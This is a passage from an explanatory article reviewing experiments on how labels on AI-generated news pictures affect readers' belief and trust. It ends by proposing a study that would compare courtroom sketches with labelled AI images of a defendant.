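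The evidence that people object more to AI in political coverage is fairly consistent. The Reuters Institute found in 2024 that people were less comfortable with AI in news about politics and international affairs than in news about arts and lifestyle, though it asked about AI in general, not pictures. In focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), one participant did not care whether a picture of a dog or a pie had a label, but said that one of a politician or a global event "should definitely be labeled". Most of the 18 participants, who lived in the US and eight EU countries, eventually preferred labels on every AI image because they could not agree where to draw the line.

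There is less evidence on photorealism. The 26% figure refers to a "realistic" image, but the institute did not ask the same people about a cartoon or a pastel sketch. The Daily Telegraph illustrates its opinion columns with AI images that Thomson describes as photorealistic to varying degrees, but nobody seems to have measured whether its readers mind the more realistic ones more or less than the others.

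### Labels on true and false posts

Surveys record people's general opinions of AI pictures, but to measure a label's effect, researchers have to show some people a picture with a label and others the same picture without one. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues did this with several thousand Americans and found that labels generally reduced belief in misleading AI images. However, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, every picture in that experiment was both AI-made and misleading. A participant could have done well by distrusting anything with a label, without thinking about the claims.

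Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore tested true claims and real pictures too. In April 2025 they recruited 1,354 people online, about half in the US and half in the EU. Each person saw the same 24 simulated social media posts. Twelve posts made true claims and twelve made false ones, and each set had six human-made pictures and six realistic AI-generated ones. One false post used an AI picture to support the claim that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. A true one used an AI picture to illustrate news that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series.

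The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw the words "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture and no other pictures. The third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. After each post, participants said whether they believed its claim. The table compares the people who saw labels, whether accurate or not, with those who saw none.

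| Picture in the post | Claim in the post | What changed when people saw labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | They rejected the claim more often |
| AI-generated | True | They believed the claim less often |
| Human-made | False | They believed the claim more often |
| Human-made | True | No measurable change |

Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI pictures, as lawmakers want, but only slightly. Participants correctly rejected such claims 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not. Labels also reduced belief in true claims that came with AI pictures, and the statistical evidence for the two effects was about equally strong.

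The researchers also measured how well people told true claims from false ones, using a standard score on which zero means guessing. People who saw no labels scored 0.47, which means being right about 59% of the time for someone with no leaning towards belief or disbelief. People who saw labels scored 0.41. The difference is tiny and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that labels did not improve people's judgment than that they made it worse.

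Participants probably took the label as a clue to whether the claim was true, although it showed only how the picture was made. They also seem to have taken the lack of a label as reassurance. Other researchers had already found this with fact-checking labels, which can make people trust unlabelled posts because they assume that somebody has checked them. In a separate experiment that Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, participants similarly confused the credibility of provenance data with the credibility of the picture it described.

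This could cause trouble for a newspaper that reports a trial accurately and adds a labelled AI picture. Suppose its article about Martin Hale, the imaginary defendant, quotes the pathologist correctly. If readers behave as these participants did, some will doubt the quotation because of the label on the picture beside it. They may be more inclined to trust an old photograph that another outlet has put in the wrong context, because it has no label.

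An unlabelled AI picture also becomes more dangerous when people rely on labels. MS NOW, for example, could not have labelled its portrait of Alex Pretti, because it did not know that the picture was AI-altered. Participants who saw some wrong labels kept following the labels, and were more likely to believe false claims with AI pictures than participants who saw only correct labels.

Readers can't easily make up for a missing label by looking closely. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See*, asked 136 people without special training to tell real evidence photographs from AI-generated ones. The pictures showed things such as damaged cars and spoiled food, not people. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51% of the time with pictures from the two strongest image generators, about the same as guessing. Four AI models never mistook a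 real photograph for a fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the pictures from one of those generators.

Participants in the experiment with 24 posts liked the labels more than the results justified. About 76% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought they had noticed AI pictures without a label, and 49% thought they had seen human-made pictures with one. The researchers concede that the wording of the questions may have encouraged those answers. People relied on the labels despite their suspicions.

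Some features of the experiment limit what newsrooms can learn from it. The researchers blurred the names of the accounts that posted the claims, so participants could not take a newspaper's reputation into account. Participants also knew they were looking for false claims, and half of the claims were false, far more than a reader would expect from a reputable newspaper. People scrolling through real news are probably less alert, so they could be more likely to miss a label, or more likely to rely on it instead of examining the claim.

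### The transparency dilemma

Readers can learn from a label how journalists worked, but the label can also lower their trust in the work, even when the work is accurate. Researchers call this the "transparency dilemma". Most experiments on it used written news, so they are indirect evidence about pictures.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and the UK. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the whole headline with nobody supervising it.

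Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon gave 1,483 Americans AI-generated articles. People trusted the articles less when they were labelled as such, although they did not judge them less accurate or fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news most. Listing an article's sources removed most of the effect. Law&Crime could cite a source for the words in its Combs videos, which came from a transcript, but not for the expressions, which were invented.

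Two experiments used material closer to news pictures. In one, summarised in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), people saw headlines with an image. Participants found news with an AI label less credible whether or not it was political, but they were less willing to share it only when it was political. This is consistent with the surveys in which people were warier of AI in political news.

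In the other experiment, reported in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated professional-looking headshots that they believed were social media profile pictures. They rated the AI-generated headshots higher for quality than professional photographs of the same people, but rated a picture lower when told that AI had made it. These findings may not apply to court reporting, because people choose flattering profile pictures of themselves, while a defendant does not choose how a newspaper shows him.

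Prajod and colleagues then tested how much a newsroom should disclose. In a laboratory, 40 people read short political and lifestyle articles that the researchers had produced from real news stories with ChatGPT. Some articles had no disclosure, some had a single line about AI, and others had a paragraph that described what AI had done, confirmed that a human editor had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

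Readers trusted the articles less when they had a detailed disclosure paragraph, and fewer said they would subscribe to the fictional outlet that had published them. A single-line disclosure made little difference to either measure. Participants could also spend tokens, which they wrongly believed were limited, to see an article's source. They checked sources least when there was no disclosure and most when there was a detailed one. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

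Forty people is a small sample for a design with this many combinations. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so tiredness or growing suspicion may explain some of the differences. The researchers told participants to read the disclosure, which an ordinary reader might skip. The detailed disclosure may also have raised new worries, because a reader who learns that AI helped with "fact-check suggestions", and where to report mistakes, has more reason to expect mistakes than one who reads a single vague line.

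Editors would be mistaken to use a short label, or none, for the sake of business. Only 33% of people in the 2025 Reuters Institute survey thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, so trust in newsroom AI is already low. Participants in focus groups held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues said that mislabelled AI images would badly damage their trust in an otherwise credible institution that shared them. None of the experiments on written news measured how readers react when they later discover that a newspaper had hidden its use of AI.

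Readers are misled if a label makes them trust an accurate article less, but they are right to trust an invented picture of Hale sobbing less. A good label on that picture would lead readers to disregard the sob and still believe the pathologist's testimony. The experiments can't show whether any label does this, because participants judged a post, headline or article as a whole.

### High marks for a panda

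One study appears to contradict this. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Mechanism Study on AIGC Assisted Image Production for Special Coverage*, reported "strong audience acceptance" of AI images made for journalism. One of the four researchers works for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The pictures, whose main character was a digital panda, came from Xinhua's promotional project for the Paris Olympics.

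The team first used three commercial image generators to make realistic news pictures of a military drone, a flood rescue and pupils walking to a village school. The pictures had distorted poses and faces, and symbols that did not fit the scene. The team then developed a more controlled method. Editors approved the prompts, specially trained software kept the panda's appearance consistent, and people corrected the pictures along the way.

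Yang and colleagues showed six pictures made in this way to 102 people aged 12 to 60, who scored them from one to five. The average was 4.82 for the consistency of the character's face and pose, 4.46 for how well the action, setting and symbols fitted together, and 4.58 for suitability for journalism. They convert the last figure into "approximately 92%", which is 4.58 divided by five, not the share of people who accepted the pictures.

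The raters also did not score photographs, an illustrator's drawings, or the faulty pictures from the first experiment, so we can't tell whether 4.58 is high for this group. Yang and colleagues describe the review as blind and do not report testing a label. If the raters did not know that AI had made the pictures, their scores don't show how people respond to pictures they know to be synthetic.

Yang and colleagues report an average score of 4.82 with a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, of 0.12. If raters gave whole numbers from one to five, the smallest possible standard deviation with that average would be about 0.38, with 82% giving a five and the rest a four. The published figure must therefore describe averages of some kind, so it doesn't show how much individual raters disagreed.

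The study shows that editors can get consistent AI pictures of an invented character if they supervise the AI closely. It is not evidence that audiences would accept AI pictures of real people, because the character is a panda, which has no reputation, and nobody expects pictures of it to record real events. Yang and colleagues seem to recognise such limits. Their checklist for editors gives "high-risk reconstruction" as an example of when not to generate a picture at all, and a re-creation of testimony in a sex-trafficking trial would surely qualify.

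### Believing a picture known to be synthetic

Labelling a picture as AI can inform people without changing the impression it makes on them. Jim Acosta, for example, knew that Joaquin Oliver's avatar was AI but still felt he had spoken with Joaquin.

In the experiment with 24 posts, participants believed the false claim about 15% of the time even when the AI picture was labelled, compared with 18% when it was not. They had read beforehand that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated. Those who believed the claim did not necessarily believe the picture, since someone could accept that a picture of a hospital riot was AI-generated and still think, for other reasons, that the riot had happened.

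In a more direct test, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos in which somebody appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. They first warned some viewers that the video was fake. The warning weakened the video's influence but did not remove it. Even viewers who said they believed the warning relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty. That is uncomfortably close to a court case, although a confession is much stronger evidence than a facial expression.

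A picture's content matters as well as its label. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the AI image beside them was realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence for the claim. They also found early signs that paying attention to a picture's properties could reduce belief in false headlines without affecting belief in true ones.

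This somewhat supports On the Docket's decision to make the justices look slightly cartoonish. If realism increases belief, a less realistic Chief Justice Roberts should mislead fewer people about his gestures. But the finding concerns false headlines, whereas On the Docket's audio is authentic. Nobody has tested whether the cartoonish style also makes people doubt the voices.

A drawing can also look like evidence without being realistic, as the fake courtroom sketch of Sam Bankman-Fried showed. An editor who chooses a sketch style to avoid deceiving readers may therefore lose the advantage that On the Docket gets from its cartoon-like style.

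A picture can do harm even if nobody believes it. *Seeing is believing* (Anstead and Cammaerts, 2025) examines visual misinformation during elections in Belgium, France, the UK and the US, and argues that its dangers go beyond its credibility. One example is the White House's photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, which was altered to show her crying. By the next day, anyone following the story could see that she had not cried, but the picture still exposed her to ridicule. An experiment that measures only whether people believe a picture would miss that harm.

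### The missing comparison with courtroom sketches

No published experiment appears to have compared a labelled AI picture of a named defendant with a courtroom sketch of the same person, a re-creation based on a transcript with a plain reading of it, or a dead person's avatar with a relative speaking for them. The nearest work on moving pictures may be a University of Surrey thesis by Bötel-Azzinnaro (2025), which compared how audiences judge real footage and AI-generated visuals in nonfiction films. But documentary viewers usually see a finished story, while people following a trial may be forming an opinion about someone the jury has yet to judge.

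Researchers could test the courtroom comparison without involving a real defendant. They could stage a short murder hearing with actors, film it, and ask a courtroom artist to draw it. As in Hale's case, the defendant would sit calmly while a pathologist testified. The researchers would then write one accurate news report that did not mention his expression, and show it to several groups, each with a different picture.

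| Picture beside the report | Credit line | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | What readers imagine from the words alone |
| Artist's sketch, calm | The artist's name | How much a drawn sketch changes that impression |
| The same sketch, calm | "AI-generated image" | Whether the label alone lowers trust |
| AI pastel sketch, sobbing | "AI-generated image" | Whether readers believe an invented expression in a drawing |
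| AI photorealistic picture, sobbing | "AI-generated image" | Whether realism makes them believe it more |
| The same photorealistic picture, sobbing | "AI-generated image. The defendant sat calmly." | Whether a caption that corrects the picture works better |

Showing people the artist's own drawing with a false AI credit is a small deception, which the researchers would have to explain afterwards. It is justified because they could not otherwise separate people's dislike of AI from their opinion of the drawing.

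The most important question would be how the defendant behaved while the pathologist spoke, with "the report doesn't say" among the possible answers. If people who saw the labelled picture of him sobbing were much more likely to say he had sobbed than people who saw no picture, the label would have failed, even if they liked it. The researchers should also ask how likely the defendant is to be guilty, whether the pathologist's evidence was reported accurately, and whether people trust the newspaper, to find out whether readers reject only the invented part or the whole report. Asking again a week later, without the picture, would show whether people remember the face but forget the caption.

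The experiment would need to be large to detect an effect as small as the one Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. If each person judged one picture, the researchers would need about 2,750 people for each version, or about 16,500 for six versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 82.1% and 84.9%. If the label instead cut the share of people who believed the sob happened from 50% to 40%, fewer than 400 for each version would be enough. Showing each person several pictures would also reduce the number of people needed, but after the first few questions about defendants' faces, participants would probably start studying the pictures more closely than newspaper readers do.
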